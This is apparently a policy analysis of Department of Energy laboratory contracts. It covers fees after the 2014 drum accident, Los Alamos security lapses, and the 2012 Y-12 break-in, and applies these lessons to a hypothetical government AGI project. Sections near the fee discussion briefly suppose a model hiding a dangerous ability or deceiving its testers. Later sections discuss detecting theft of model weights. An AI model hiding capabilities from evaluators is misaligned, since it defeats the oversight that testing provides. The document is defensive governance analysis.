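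Some of the waste contained nitrate salts, which can feed a fire by supplying oxygen. Workers needed to absorb the remaining liquid, and a mineral absorbent would have been safe. But the laboratory's written procedure called for an organic one, and they used a wheat-based cat litter, which added fuel to the mixture. One drum packed this way in December 2013 passed the laboratory's checks and went to Carlsbad.

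On the night of February 14, 2014, the drum overheated and burst. Nobody was underground, but an air monitor detected radiation, and a small amount escaped to the surface through the ventilation system. Tests later found low levels of internal contamination in 22 workers. A DOE accident investigation board traced the reaction to the drum's contents and to failures in how Los Alamos had written and reviewed its procedures. The repository didn't resume burying waste until January 2017, so other DOE sites had to keep waste they had planned to ship.

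For fiscal year 2014, NNSA paid LANS $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million in fees, a loss of about 90 percent. LANS also failed to earn another year on its contract, and NNSA took back a year LANS had earned earlier. Under the current wording of the conditional-fee clause, an accident that leads to a federal investigation board is a first-degree failure, so the contracting officer could take the entire fee.

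This was a severe penalty by DOE's standards, and it fell on the company responsible for the drum. But it came after the damage, and $57 million was far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that recovery cost, most of which the government paid. The case also shows a weakness in rewarding punctual delivery. LANS was close to meeting an important deadline, and until the drum burst, faster shipping looked like good performance.

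### Does the fee matter to a university?

Triad belongs to a non-profit and two public university systems, which don't have shareholders seeking profit as an ordinary company does. The University of California's annual budget exceeds $50 billion, so its share of a $50 million fee is less than 0.1% of that budget. The money still has some value to the university, which has used its laboratory fees to fund research grants, but losing a few hundred thousand dollars for slow reporting would hardly trouble its governing board.

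The award fee doesn't directly reach the people who do the work. A technician who packs a drum wrongly doesn't share in the profit. For a penalty to affect how staff work, the parent organisations have to put pressure on managers, for example by replacing them or tying their bonuses to the rating.

The experience at Los Alamos is some reason to doubt that a larger fee solves this. In the last years that the University of California ran the laboratory alone, its fee was about $8 million a year. The contract that brought in LANS in 2006 raised the maximum to more than $70 million, partly to attract industrial companies with experience of running hazardous sites. The drum accident happened under the higher fee. One accident can't show that the fee failed, because nobody knows what would have happened under the old fee.

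A common reply is that operators care more about their reputation than about their fees. NNSA publishes its ratings, and federal agencies check a shared database of contractors' past performance when awarding new work. Universities also want to be known for great science and to avoid the bad publicity of a radiation leak. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel on the nuclear weapons enterprise favoured replacing award fees with fixed fees and rewarding performance with contract extensions. This would remove much of the annual argument over percentages while keeping an incentive that every parent organisation understands.

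Reputation works best as an incentive when failures are public. It gives an operator less reason to fix problems that outsiders will never see, and some reason to hide them. The public also learns little about who is doing well from ratings of 89 to 92 percent. The fee may therefore be most useful as a formal signal. A parent organisation that ignores a paragraph of criticism may still ask its laboratory director why a score fell from 93 to 75.

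### What an AGI fee could buy

At Los Alamos, the fee is about 1.1 percent of annual spending. If the government's AGI project spent $50 billion a year and paid at the same rate, the operator could earn about $550 million a year. That is small relative to the value of the parent organisation, which in the invented example is a leading AI company. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and one percent of that is $3.8 billion, almost seven times the entire annual fee.

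The fee would therefore be a weak defence against the conflict of interest in this project. Suppose that reporting a flaw in a training method would reduce the parent company's value by 1 percent. If half the fee were at risk and 15 percent of that half depended on safety, a perfect safety score would be worth about $41 million. The parent company would lose roughly 90 times as much if the flaw were reported. Raising the fee enough to offset that loss would be prohibitively expensive, so the agency would have to rely on its own access to the test results and on rules separating the two businesses.

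Some goals would be fairly easy to score because officials could check the results within the year and without relying on the operator's judgment. The agency could measure the data center's uptime, whether the operator stayed within its budget, and how quickly it reported incidents. It could also hire outside attackers to try to steal the model weights, and score the operator's security on the results.

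Progress towards AGI is harder to judge. If the agency paid for results on a fixed set of tests, the operator would have a reason to train models for those tests. If officials rated the work instead, they would need to understand the research well enough to distinguish an impressive demonstration from a real advance. The goals might also become outdated within months. NNSA can change a plan during the year, and it added outcomes for the second half of the year to Livermore's 2026 plan, according to NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. But at Los Alamos, several officials, including the fee-determining official, must agree to such changes.

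Safety may be impossible to score directly. A year without an accident could mean that the operator was careful or lucky, or that a model was hiding a dangerous ability. An operator that stopped a training run because of a false alarm would miss its target, even if the evidence it had justified stopping. The agency could score conduct instead, such as whether the operator completed every required test and followed the rules on when to stop. It could also promise not to reduce the mission score for a justified stop.

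The conditional-fee clause would need rewriting as well. Its security provisions cover classified information and grade a failure mainly by the level of classification. If the agency hadn't classified the model weights and they were stolen, the operator might lose none of its fee under those provisions. The safety provisions mostly cover injuries, exposures and environmental harm, and a model that deceives its testers causes none of these at first. A new version could list theft of the weights, an unauthorised training run and concealed test results as first-degree failures.

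The agency could also make security a condition of the award fee instead of one goal among several. If it paid no award fee when security scored below 50 percent, the operator in the $50 million example would lose all $42.1 million, not just $4.5 million. The operator would then have much more reason to protect the weights, but also more reason to hide a breach. The rule would be safe only if the agency's own staff or outside testers produced the security score.

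## Security failures at Los Alamos, 1999 to 2008

An agency can reward good security only if it finds out when security has failed. Los Alamos had four notorious failures between 1999 and 2006, and the laboratory's routine checks revealed only one of them, which turned out to be a false alarm. Investigators found one of the others while looking into a different suspected leak, another was discovered because of a wildfire, and local police found the last by chance during a drug case.

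The University of California, whose contract made it responsible for security, ran the laboratory until LANS took over in June 2006.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist at Los Alamos, broke the rule that classified files had to stay on classified computers and approved media. *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (Dat, 2000) reported that he had moved 806 megabytes of classified data to an unsecured computer and copied data onto 15 tapes in 1993, 1994 and 1997. That is equivalent to more than 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2001).

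The government had suspected Lee for years but didn't discover the copying until March 1999. In 1994 it received credible information that he had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. From 1996 the FBI investigated whether he had given China the design of the W-88 warhead, relying on an inquiry by DOE. The Attorney General's Review Team, a Justice Department inquiry, later found that DOE staff had made "significant and material misrepresentations" to the FBI at the outset.

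FBI agents wanted to see Lee's computer files, but neither they nor the DOE counterintelligence official they asked knew that he had signed a form consenting to monitoring. In 1997 the Justice Department turned down the FBI's request for electronic surveillance. The FBI asked the laboratory's director to leave Lee's access unchanged so that he wouldn't become suspicious, and the director agreed. In December 1998 DOE had a contractor give Lee a polygraph test. The examiners wrongly reported that he had passed, and the FBI nearly closed the case. Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes were still in his office on the day of the test.

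Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, and the government arrested him in December on 59 counts of mishandling classified data. It never charged him with giving the data to China. A senior laboratory manager testified that, in the wrong hands, the files could "change the global strategic balance", and Lee was held without bail in solitary confinement.

The case collapsed in September 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count and Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Parker apologised to Lee for his treatment and said the executive branch had led the court "astray" about the need to detain him. He blamed top officials at the Justice Department and DOE for embarrassing the nation. Freeh defended the plea deal as a way to learn what had happened to the files in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*. Lee swore he had destroyed the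 tapes, but the government hadn't found them by the end of 2001.

Some officials said that investigators had singled Lee out because of his Taiwanese origin. *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reports that the Justice Department's review rejected this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report also rejected it, but called his harsh detention troubling. If Lee was so dangerous, it was hard to explain why the government had left him free, without electronic surveillance, for nine months after it learned of the tapes.

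### The hard drives behind the photocopier

In 2000 the laboratory lost track of two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards. They held technical information on US and Russian nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today. The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear terrorism, kept them in a vault as part of its laptop kits. Team members had to account for the drives whenever they took them out. Anyone who noticed a loss had eight hours to report it to the laboratory's heads of weapons and security.

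On May 7, as a wildfire approached, team members went to move a kit to a safer vault and found that its two drives were gone. One of them replaced the drives with a pair from another kit, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000). The laboratory closed the next day because of the fire. Staff returned on May 22, began searching on May 24, and told the director on May 31. On June 16 someone found both missing drives behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the weapons design division's secure area.

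Nobody could say how long the hard drives had been missing. The last formal audit was in January. FBI investigators thought the drives had probably disappeared on March 28 (Orr, 2000, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*). The laboratory's director, John C. Browne, told senators that someone might have seen them in April, but he had little confidence in those sightings because nobody had properly documented them (Browne, 2000, *Testimony of John C. Browne*).

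Some employees argued that they hadn't reported the loss late. Until May 30, they said, another laboratory might have had the drives for an exercise, so the drives weren't yet "missing". Managers replied that the eight hours had started on May 7, when team members first noticed the problem. Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton, who reviewed the incident for the President, thought that anyone who considered a three-week delay acceptable either didn't understand the rule or didn't respect it (*Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, 2000).

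They also asked who was responsible for the drives, and got different answers:

- Some DOE officials who oversaw the team thought that the laboratory's managers were responsible.
- The laboratory's managers thought that DOE was essentially responsible, especially after it had appointed a "security czar".
- The laboratory's security staff thought that the team was exempt from their normal oversight.
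- A former chair of the University of California's advisory committee on the laboratories had "no idea" that the university was responsible, although its contract plainly said so.

Six laboratory officials were suspended over the late report, according to the Chicago Tribune (2000). The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that six House Democrats urged DOE to end the university's contract. Baker and Hamilton found that the criminal investigation had devastated morale. FBI agents had taken over workspaces, and some employees had taken second mortgages to pay for lawyers.

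### The disks that never existed

Baker and Hamilton recommended bar codes for classified disks. Bar codes make it possible to check each disk against a list, but the check is reliable only if the list is accurate.

On July 7, 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos failed to find two classified disks. According to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004), the laboratory had already reported similar problems in December and May, and its director, Peter Nanos, told staff that anyone who found security trivial or inconvenient should work elsewhere. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. On July 16 Nanos stopped all but critical work, and DOE soon halted work with classified disks at its other sites.

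By mid-August, reports were circulating that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). DOE and the FBI confirmed this. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how staff had entered bar codes for two disks that were never made, and how employees later falsified the inventory to hide the error.

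The shutdown continued because it also addressed safety. Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, including about 430 that staff had to fix before restarting work. Low-risk work resumed within about a month, but some hazardous work didn't fully resume until May 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million. NNSA estimated $370 million, which it considered an upper limit because the estimate treated whole units as closed until their last activity restarted. GAO couldn't determine the true cost because the laboratory hadn't tracked how much time employees spent on the shutdown.

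The government paid most of the bill because NNSA decided that almost all the costs were allowable under the contract. NNSA proposed to reject only $14.3 million, which it was still disputing with the university in November 2005. It also imposed a multimillion-dollar penalty on the university for poor inventory control and security failures, according to a press report reposted by Information Security News.

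GAO thought the decision to reimburse the costs was reasonable. The contract allowed shutdowns for serious safety and security problems, and NNSA had taken part in all the main decisions, so it was hard to blame the university for how long the shutdown lasted. Other DOE sites reported spending another $13.2 million, mostly on checking and securing their own disks.

### The files in a former worker's home

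On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos went to the home of a 22-year-old woman who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor. A man renting a room there went to jail on drug and probation charges, according to The Vindicator's *Security has major flaws*. The police also found a flash drive with images of classified documents, and several hundred printed pages that appeared to come from the laboratory.

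She had been scanning classified documents in a secure room for a digital archive, a project that ran from September 2005 to August 2006. DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, examined how the files could have been removed. His report, *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, concluded that deliberate violations appeared to be the root cause, but that weak controls had created the opportunity.

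After the Lee case, the Secretary of Energy ordered the laboratory to make it physically impossible to move classified files to unclassified devices. Seven years later, the USB ports on the classified computers in the scanning room still worked. The laboratory had bought locking racks for such computers, but managers decided that computers inside vaults didn't need them. Laboratory officials told Friedman that locking the racks could have prevented the download. The worker also had access to a classified printer that she didn't need, in a room so noisy that her colleagues couldn't hear it running.

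The person in charge of computer security for the room was responsible for a network spread over 22 square miles and didn't know about the scanning project. That person had delegated most of the work to system administrators, who could approve their own actions. When the laboratory surveyed its computer security officers, 62 percent of those identified could supervise their own work.

Federal checks were even weaker. NNSA's site office had the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees to review classified computer systems, and they had no time to visit the systems. DOE's independent inspectors normally came every two years but hadn't completed an inspection for about four years, partly because of the 2004 shutdown and partly because inspections paused while the laboratory changed operators.

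In January 2008 GAO described the case as one of the most serious types of security incident. The full damage may never be known. In July 2007 DOE had ordered the laboratory to correct the management problems behind the incident. It also imposed fines.

### Operator, agency or the seam between them

Some of these failures were the fault of one party. Others happened because the operator and the government relied on each other, gave conflicting instructions or didn't share what they knew.

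| Episode | Operator's failures | Government's failures | Failures between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 1999–2000 | Didn't stop him moving classified files | Misinformed the FBI, misread the polygraph and overstated the case for detention | Investigators didn't learn of his consent to monitoring |
| Hard drives, 2000 | Lost track of the drives and reported the loss late | Spread authority over several offices | Each side thought the other was responsible for security |
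| Nonexistent disks, 2004 | Kept a false inventory, which employees then falsified further | Took months to get usable cost records | Neither could say what the shutdown had cost |
| Scanned files, 2006 | Left ports open and racks unlocked | Had too few reviewers and left the 1999 order out of its policies | Contract terms conflicted with security rules |

In 2006, the subcontractor could satisfy its contract only by breaking a security rule. Laboratory purchasing staff required it to bring its own scanners, but NNSA policy banned equipment that the government didn't own from the classified network. Staff also disagreed about whether security plans had to list scanners and printers. One laboratory official cited an NNSA instruction to leave them out, but the NNSA official who had supposedly given it denied doing so.

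The handling of the 1999 order on ports left a similar gap. DOE's Albuquerque office passed the order on to the three laboratories it supervised, but neither DOE nor NNSA added the requirement to its written security policy. An official who later checked Los Alamos against that policy would not have found the port requirement there.

### Culture, oversight or too many rules?

Many critics blamed the laboratory's culture. One senator described a "culture of indifference" to security at DOE, and a 1999 presidential panel led by former senator Warren Rudman found chronic security problems across the weapons laboratories. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules but thought many safety precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary. This explanation fits the late report in 2000, the falsified records in 2004, and the safety record, which the head of NNSA's site office thought was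 ten years behind other DOE sites in safe working practices.

Culture explains the 2006 case less well. The worker was a subcontractor's employee hired to scan documents, not a scientist who put research ahead of secrecy. An indifferent culture might explain why nobody locked the racks, but it doesn't explain why NNSA had so few reviewers. Baker and Hamilton had also met many scientists who cared deeply about security, although these conversations took place after a scandal, when few scientists would have admitted that they didn't care.

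Weak oversight is a better explanation for the 2006 failure, and confused oversight for the one in 2000. Baker and Hamilton counted at least five DOE headquarters offices involved in Los Alamos's security, besides NNSA, field offices and the university. More overseers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because each could assume that another was in charge. Baker and Hamilton recommended a single line of responsibility from the head of NNSA, which Congress had just created, down to each employee. Even good federal oversight, though, would probably not have stopped someone from leaving two small drives behind a photocopier.

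Baker and Hamilton found no evidence that official policies had caused the loss of the drives, and the eight-hour rule was simple. But many employees blamed the rules, and Baker and Hamilton worried that these were "needlessly complex". They heard that some staff couldn't run long computer programs because they weren't allowed to leave them unattended during bathroom breaks. In 2006 the problem was partly that the laboratory had ignored useful controls, such as disabling ports, that would have taken little of most scientists' time.

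The strictness of the rules may better explain why people hid mistakes. Employees told Baker and Hamilton that DOE's Albuquerque office had once encouraged them to report violations, but that after reports rose, officials "started coming after us". One employee had become too frightened to talk to the security staff at all. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report lapses without fear of excessive punishment. Such fear may also be why employees falsified records in 2004 rather than admit a clerical error, though it doesn't excuse them.

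The change of operator in 2006 is a poor test of whether the University of California was the problem. The police found the files less than five months after LANS took over, and most of the scanning took place under the university. The university was also one of LANS's owners, and many of the same people still worked at the laboratory. The episode therefore doesn't show that LANS was as bad as its predecessor, but it does show that changing the contract isn't enough to get ports closed or federal reviewers hired.

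When LANS took over, it listed computer security as a "preexisting condition" that it lacked the resources to fix quickly. The university hadn't carried out most of NNSA's requirements, and the laboratory said it didn't have enough money to carry them out. Three weeks before the police found the files, the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned that a planned 30 percent cut in funding for computer security would put classified information at risk.

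Security improved in some ways under both operators. The number of classified disks and other removable media that the laboratory could lose fell from more than 80,000 in 2003 to about 20,000 after the shutdown and some 4,300 by 2008. But GAO's 2008 review of NNSA and Los Alamos also cited 57 incidents in recent years in which classified information was or might have been compromised, 37 of them in the most serious category. GAO doubted that the improvements would last, because the laboratory's plans covered only the short term and NNSA's fee didn't sufficiently reward lasting progress.

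### Guarding something a thief can copy

Lee and the scanning worker took copies, so even a perfect inventory would have found nothing missing. The same would be true if someone stole the weights of an AI model. The government would still own the weights and could still run the model, and it might not learn of the theft until another country used the model.

An AGI project would therefore need to control and record copying, not just count disks. It could disable ports, lock the racks, encrypt the weights and limit how much data can leave the site. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, more than a thousand times what Lee copied, so copying them would be easier to spot than copying a few documents. The agency should also keep its own record of who opened the files, on a system that the operator's administrators can't alter. Otherwise an insider could copy the weights and then delete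 the evidence.

Training methods are harder to protect because a valuable one might fit on a page or in a researcher's memory. Baker and Hamilton observed that Los Alamos scientists left work every day with the most sensitive nuclear secrets in their heads, and that no guard or fence could prevent this. In the hypothetical AGI project, the agency would have to decide which methods were secret, and put that in writing, before researchers moved back to the parent company, so that they would know what they couldn't share.

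Keeping a model's weights at a government site protects only the copy there. Los Alamos's guards can protect the OpenAI model on the Venado supercomputer, for example, but not the copies in OpenAI's own data centers. If an AGI operator's parent company kept a copy of the project's weights, a thief could steal them from whichever site was less secure.

Aschenbrenner, Belfield, and Harris and Harris all doubt that companies' existing security is good enough, though they also favour a larger government role and so have reason to stress the danger. Los Alamos had armed guards, secure vaults and security clearances, but insiders still removed its secrets, so a government site would help most against outsiders.

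The project would also need a plan for suspected theft. Investigators may want a suspect to keep working, as the FBI did with Lee, while whoever guards the weights will want to cut off access at once. The contract could let the agency quietly restrict a suspect's access to the most valuable files while the investigation continues. It should also set a reporting deadline that runs from when someone first notices a discrepancy, so that staff can't spend three weeks deciding whether something is missing before they report it.

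If a false alarm shut down a project spending $50 billion a year, each idle day would cost about $137 million, more than Los Alamos's own estimate for its entire 2004 shutdown. If the project could isolate the servers that held the weights, it could keep the rest of the site running while officials checked whether anyone had copied the weights. Even then, someone who had mislabelled a file might hesitate to report it if the mistake could stop a training run. Penalising late reports rather than honest mistakes would help too, with the harshest penalties for anyone who falsified a record.

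## The 2012 break-in at Y-12

In 2012, three outsiders cut through the fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, and Gregory Friedman, the Department of Energy's inspector general, called it the department's Fort Knox. Two contractors shared the job of protecting the site, and federal officials relied largely on what those contractors reported about themselves.

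### The night of July 28

The intruders were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans aged 57 and 63, according to FindLaw's *United States of America v. Michael R. Walli*. The first fence they cut, on a ridge, had no-trespassing signs but no sensors. Three more fences, with sensors, surrounded the storage building. At a hearing in September 2012, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman said guards should have arrived within a minute or two of several sensors going off.

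The sensors did go off, at around 4:20 a.m., and the guard force knew about the alarms immediately. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what the guards did next:

- An officer inside the building searched the area with a movable camera. Site rules required a fixed one, partly because an intruder can watch a moving camera and dodge it. The picture showed the protesters breaking in, but the officer didn't notice them.
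- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Officers heard hammering on the outer wall and assumed that it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

Meanwhile the protesters spray-painted antiwar slogans, hung banners, splashed blood on the building and sang hymns. An officer eventually drove up but stayed in the car to take a phone call from a supervisor. He noticed the three only when they walked over to surrender. They offered him bread and read him a message about peace. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took control.

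The government keeps the length of the delay secret. The protesters never got inside the building, and Poneman said many more layers of protection lay between the fences and the uranium. But the officer could not know what was in the backpacks. The protesters were in danger too. Sharpshooters on the guard force told investigators they might have fired with a clear view.

### Broken cameras and false alarms

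A fixed camera covering the spot where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Glenn Podonsky, who headed DOE's internal inspection office, testified that workers later repaired one failed camera in 24 hours and that another had needed only a circuit breaker reset. Friedman suspected that a fault in another security device was more serious. The device had a feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was broken. Nobody knew for how long, because testers had checked only that the device was sending a signal.

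DOE required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but B&W Y-12, the company that operated the plant, didn't rank cameras as critical, so it could postpone repairs. The Pantex Plant in Texas did rank them as critical. Y-12 changed its ranking within a day of the break-in, and by March 2013 the average camera repair took six and a half hours, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The long delays therefore came largely from B&W Y-12's priorities, although the company was also short of maintenance workers because it had diverted some to install a new security system.

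Donald Alston, a retired Air Force general who reviewed DOE's security for the Secretary of Energy, testified that the new system produced hundreds of false or nuisance alarms a month. At that rate, a guard who assumed that the next alarm was false would almost always have been right.

To make up for broken equipment, Y-12 used "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to check any alarm that went off where a camera wasn't working. These measures were supposed to be temporary, but some lasted for months. They worked only if guards took every alarm seriously, which the false alarms discouraged.

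### One contract for the equipment, another for the guards

B&W Y-12 was responsible for the site's overall security, including cameras, alarms and testing, but NNSA hired a second company, WSI Oak Ridge, under a separate contract to supply the guards.

The two companies shared information badly. Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. While B&W Y-12 was installing the new security system, WSI raised many concerns and recommended delaying parts of it. A working group from both companies agreed that several of the problems were significant, but B&W Y-12's project manager put many of them off as later enhancements. An earlier mix-up at Y-12 had the same cause. In 2006 the inspector general reported that 90 new concrete barriers had gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard contractor could have supplied the correct measurements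 before construction but didn't.

Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who also reviewed DOE's security, testified that "each could point at the other". The federal side had excuses too:

| Party | What it did wrong | What it could blame |
|---|---|---|
| B&W Y-12, plant and equipment | Left cameras broken | Guards who didn't go and look, and too few maintenance workers |
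| WSI Oak Ridge, guards | Misjudged the alarms and responded badly | Broken cameras, false alarms and unannounced night work |
| Federal staff at the site | Knew about the repair backlog but didn't force repairs | Instructions to leave methods to the contractors |
| NNSA headquarters | Trusted favourable reports | Site staff who had endorsed them |

Both companies also had budget pressure as an excuse. NNSA had abandoned plans for an extra barrier around the building, though officials disagreed about whether it did so to save money. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, and WSI responded by ending nightly interior patrols and reducing roving patrols.

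A single contract would have removed some of these excuses but not all the faults, since B&W Y-12 already controlled both the cameras and the workers who repaired them, and WSI trained its own officers. Dividing the work between two companies did the most harm where one company's work depended on the other's. B&W Y-12 could leave a camera broken because the extra work fell on WSI's guards, who couldn't order the repair.

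DOE had no standard arrangement for its guards. Friedman (2013), in *Nuclear Security*, counted at least 25 separate contracts and subcontracts for nearly 4,000 guards, and suggested either consolidating them or making the guards federal employees. Alston also thought federal guards deserved serious consideration, because they would make common standards easier to enforce. He acknowledged that this would create another divide, between the guards and the operator.

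### What federal officials knew

Federal staff and contractors at Y-12 received a daily list of all degraded equipment, but nobody worked out how the faults might combine to weaken an area's security. The federal staff told investigators that they could no longer intervene, because NNSA now relied on contractors' own assurance systems. They believed they couldn't make B&W Y-12 finish a repair as long as it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official said they had been told not to evaluate "how" contractors worked, only whether the mission got done.

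People called this approach "eyes on, hands off", and officials later disagreed about whether it had ever been the policy. A senior NNSA official said it had never applied to security. Poneman blamed a misunderstanding that had spread as in a game of telephone. But about a week before the break-in, Don Cook, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes, had said he aspired to "eyes on, hands off" oversight. A DOE reform plan that Poneman wrote in 2010 had also proposed to measure success by relief from burdensome requirements and higher productivity. Site staff had good reason to think headquarters wanted them to keep out of the way.

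Headquarters had also been warned. Podonsky's inspectors found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008. NNSA confirmed in 2009 that the site had corrected them, including problems with cameras, but Podonsky believed that conditions then deteriorated. According to the Washington Post, a classified DOE report in 2010 again found broken cameras, along with sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, told Congress that he typically read the summaries of such reports but now realised he had to read every page.

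### Why the site had good ratings

Before the break-in, senior NNSA officials considered Y-12 one of the most innovative and best-performing sites in the weapons complex. The contractors assessed their own security, the federal site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and NNSA used the quarterly reports to rate the contractors. The reports and ratings therefore matched the contractors' own assessments.

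In May 2012 a more independent review, by DOE's inspection office, concluded that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The alarms did detect the intruders two months later, but the review covered only the alarm system. Detecting intruders does little good unless guards recognise the alarm as real and arrive in time. Suppose that sensors detect 95 percent of intruders, guards recognise half of those alarms as real, and they reach 80 percent of those intruders in time. The site would stop only 38 percent of intruders (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8), even though a review of its alarm system alone would be favourable.

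Sandra Finan, an Air Force general who led a review for NNSA, testified that managers had also never considered protesters separately, because they assumed that guards who could fight off terrorists could deal with any smaller threat.

Other ratings have been just as misleading. In 2008 Lawrence Livermore gave itself a passing mark for physical security, and the federal managers there agreed. When DOE's independent inspectors tested the laboratory, they gave its guards the lowest possible rating.

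Realistic tests are therefore better evidence than paperwork, but only if the people being tested don't see them in advance. On August 29, 2012, a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a written test in a Y-12 patrol car, the day before guards were due to take it, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. Friedman confirmed that guards had received the test with the answers included. Contractor staff had reviewed the draft, but a federal security official had not, because he didn't think it was his job. The guard company's staff denied intending to cheat, but Friedman found that hard to believe. Training records had also been unreliable. In 2005 inspectors found that Oak Ridge guards had spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than planned, and that official records listed the planned hours as hours completed.

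### Who paid for the failure

NNSA moved the guards under B&W Y-12's contract and later dismissed WSI. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that NNSA also told B&W Y-12 to explain within 30 days why it should keep its contract. D'Agostino told Congress that NNSA planned to adjust the contractors' payments. By March 2013, NNSA had chosen a new operator for Y-12 and Pantex under a contract that included the guards.

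Three senior managers from each company lost their positions. DOE removed the top three nuclear security officials at headquarters from their posts, and reassigned or removed three federal officials at the site. Poneman had said at an earlier hearing that no federal employee had been fired. Some disciplinary cases were still open in March 2013.

Prosecutors first charged the protesters with trespassing and damaging government property, but replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage when they refused to plead guilty, according to Courthouse News. A jury convicted them on both counts in May 2013. In February 2014 a judge sentenced Rice to 35 months in prison and the two men to 62 months each, and ordered them to pay $52,953 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee.

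In May 2015 a federal appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. According to Justia's *United States v. Walli* (2015), the protesters had caused $8,000 in damage and Y-12 had closed for 15 days, but the protesters lacked the intent to harm national defense that the Sabotage Act requires. The court upheld the property convictions, cancelled all the sentences and sent the case back to the lower court.

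### Three contractors guarding one AI model

In the invented AGI project, one operator runs the government's data center. Suppose instead that the agency hires a cloud provider to run the computers, an AI developer to train the models, and a security contractor to guard the site and its network.

Suppose that one night an analyst at the security contractor sees a large file leaving the servers that hold the model weights. The developer often moves files without warning, so the analyst assumes this is a backup. The cloud provider's access log would show who started the transfer, but it broke months ago and the provider didn't consider the repair urgent. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Afterwards the security contractor could blame the missing log, the cloud provider could blame the analyst, and the developer could point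 out that neither had asked for a schedule of its transfers.

The agency could make one company responsible for stopping a theft and give it authority to order repairs and cut the connection. The developer would best understand which transfers were normal, but its employees might be the thieves. A security contractor could watch them more independently, but might not understand what it saw. The agency could put the developer in charge of daily protection while the security contractor kept a separate log and reported directly to federal officials. The two companies would still divide the work, but the contractor would check the developer's defences rather than supply a missing part of them.

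The contracts should also classify access logs as critical equipment, set repair deadlines, and require each company to tell whoever is on watch what is broken. A federal official could approve a temporary substitute for a fixed number of days. In 2012, Pantex already required federal approval for such substitutes, known as compensatory measures, but Y-12 did not.

Outside testers could check whether all this worked by trying, without warning, to copy a dummy file of weights and timing how long it took someone to cut the connection. If it took 20 minutes, the project would fail the test, however quickly the first alarm went off. The agency would need to repeat the test regularly, since Y-12 corrected its problems after the 2008 inspection and then let them return.

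## Replacing the operator

An agency that is unhappy with an operator can criticise it, cut its fee or take the site away. Losing the site hurts the parent organisations most, but the threat only works if someone else could run it. DOE has rarely taken a site away before the operator's contract was due to end.

### How an operating contract ends

The simplest way to replace an operator is to let its contract expire, as Triad's contract for Los Alamos will in October 2028. An agency can make a contract expire sooner by declining an option or, under an award-term clause, by giving the operator poor ratings.

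When an operating contract ends, DOE's policy is to hold an open competition, which the incumbent may enter, according to a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. DOE can extend the contract without competition only if a statutory exception applies. Under the federal purchasing rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, replacing an incumbent usually depends on expecting "meaningful improvement in performance or cost". Officials also consider how a change would affect the agency's mission and how likely it is that anyone else will bid, according to SamSearch. An operator that is hard to replace therefore has a good case for an extension, even if its work is mediocre.

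The government can also terminate a contract early, for convenience or for default. To terminate for convenience, the contracting officer only has to decide that ending the contract is in the government's interest. To terminate for default, the officer needs a failure by the contractor and normally has to give it ten days' notice to correct the failure. Either way, under the standard clause for cost-reimbursement contracts, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs. A contractor in default can lose part of its fee and will find it harder to win other work, but it doesn't pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. An agency therefore gains little money by proving default, and it risks a long legal dispute over who was at fault.

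### What changes in a handover

The new operator usually has a few months to inspect the site, take on the employees, and assume the subcontracts and accounts. Then the parent organisations and the most senior managers change, but the buildings and equipment still belong to the government, and most employees keep their jobs and pensions.

Replacing the operator is therefore a modest reform. It can bring in a better director and new management systems, but most of the people who wrote the old procedures will still be there.

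### Brookhaven, 1997

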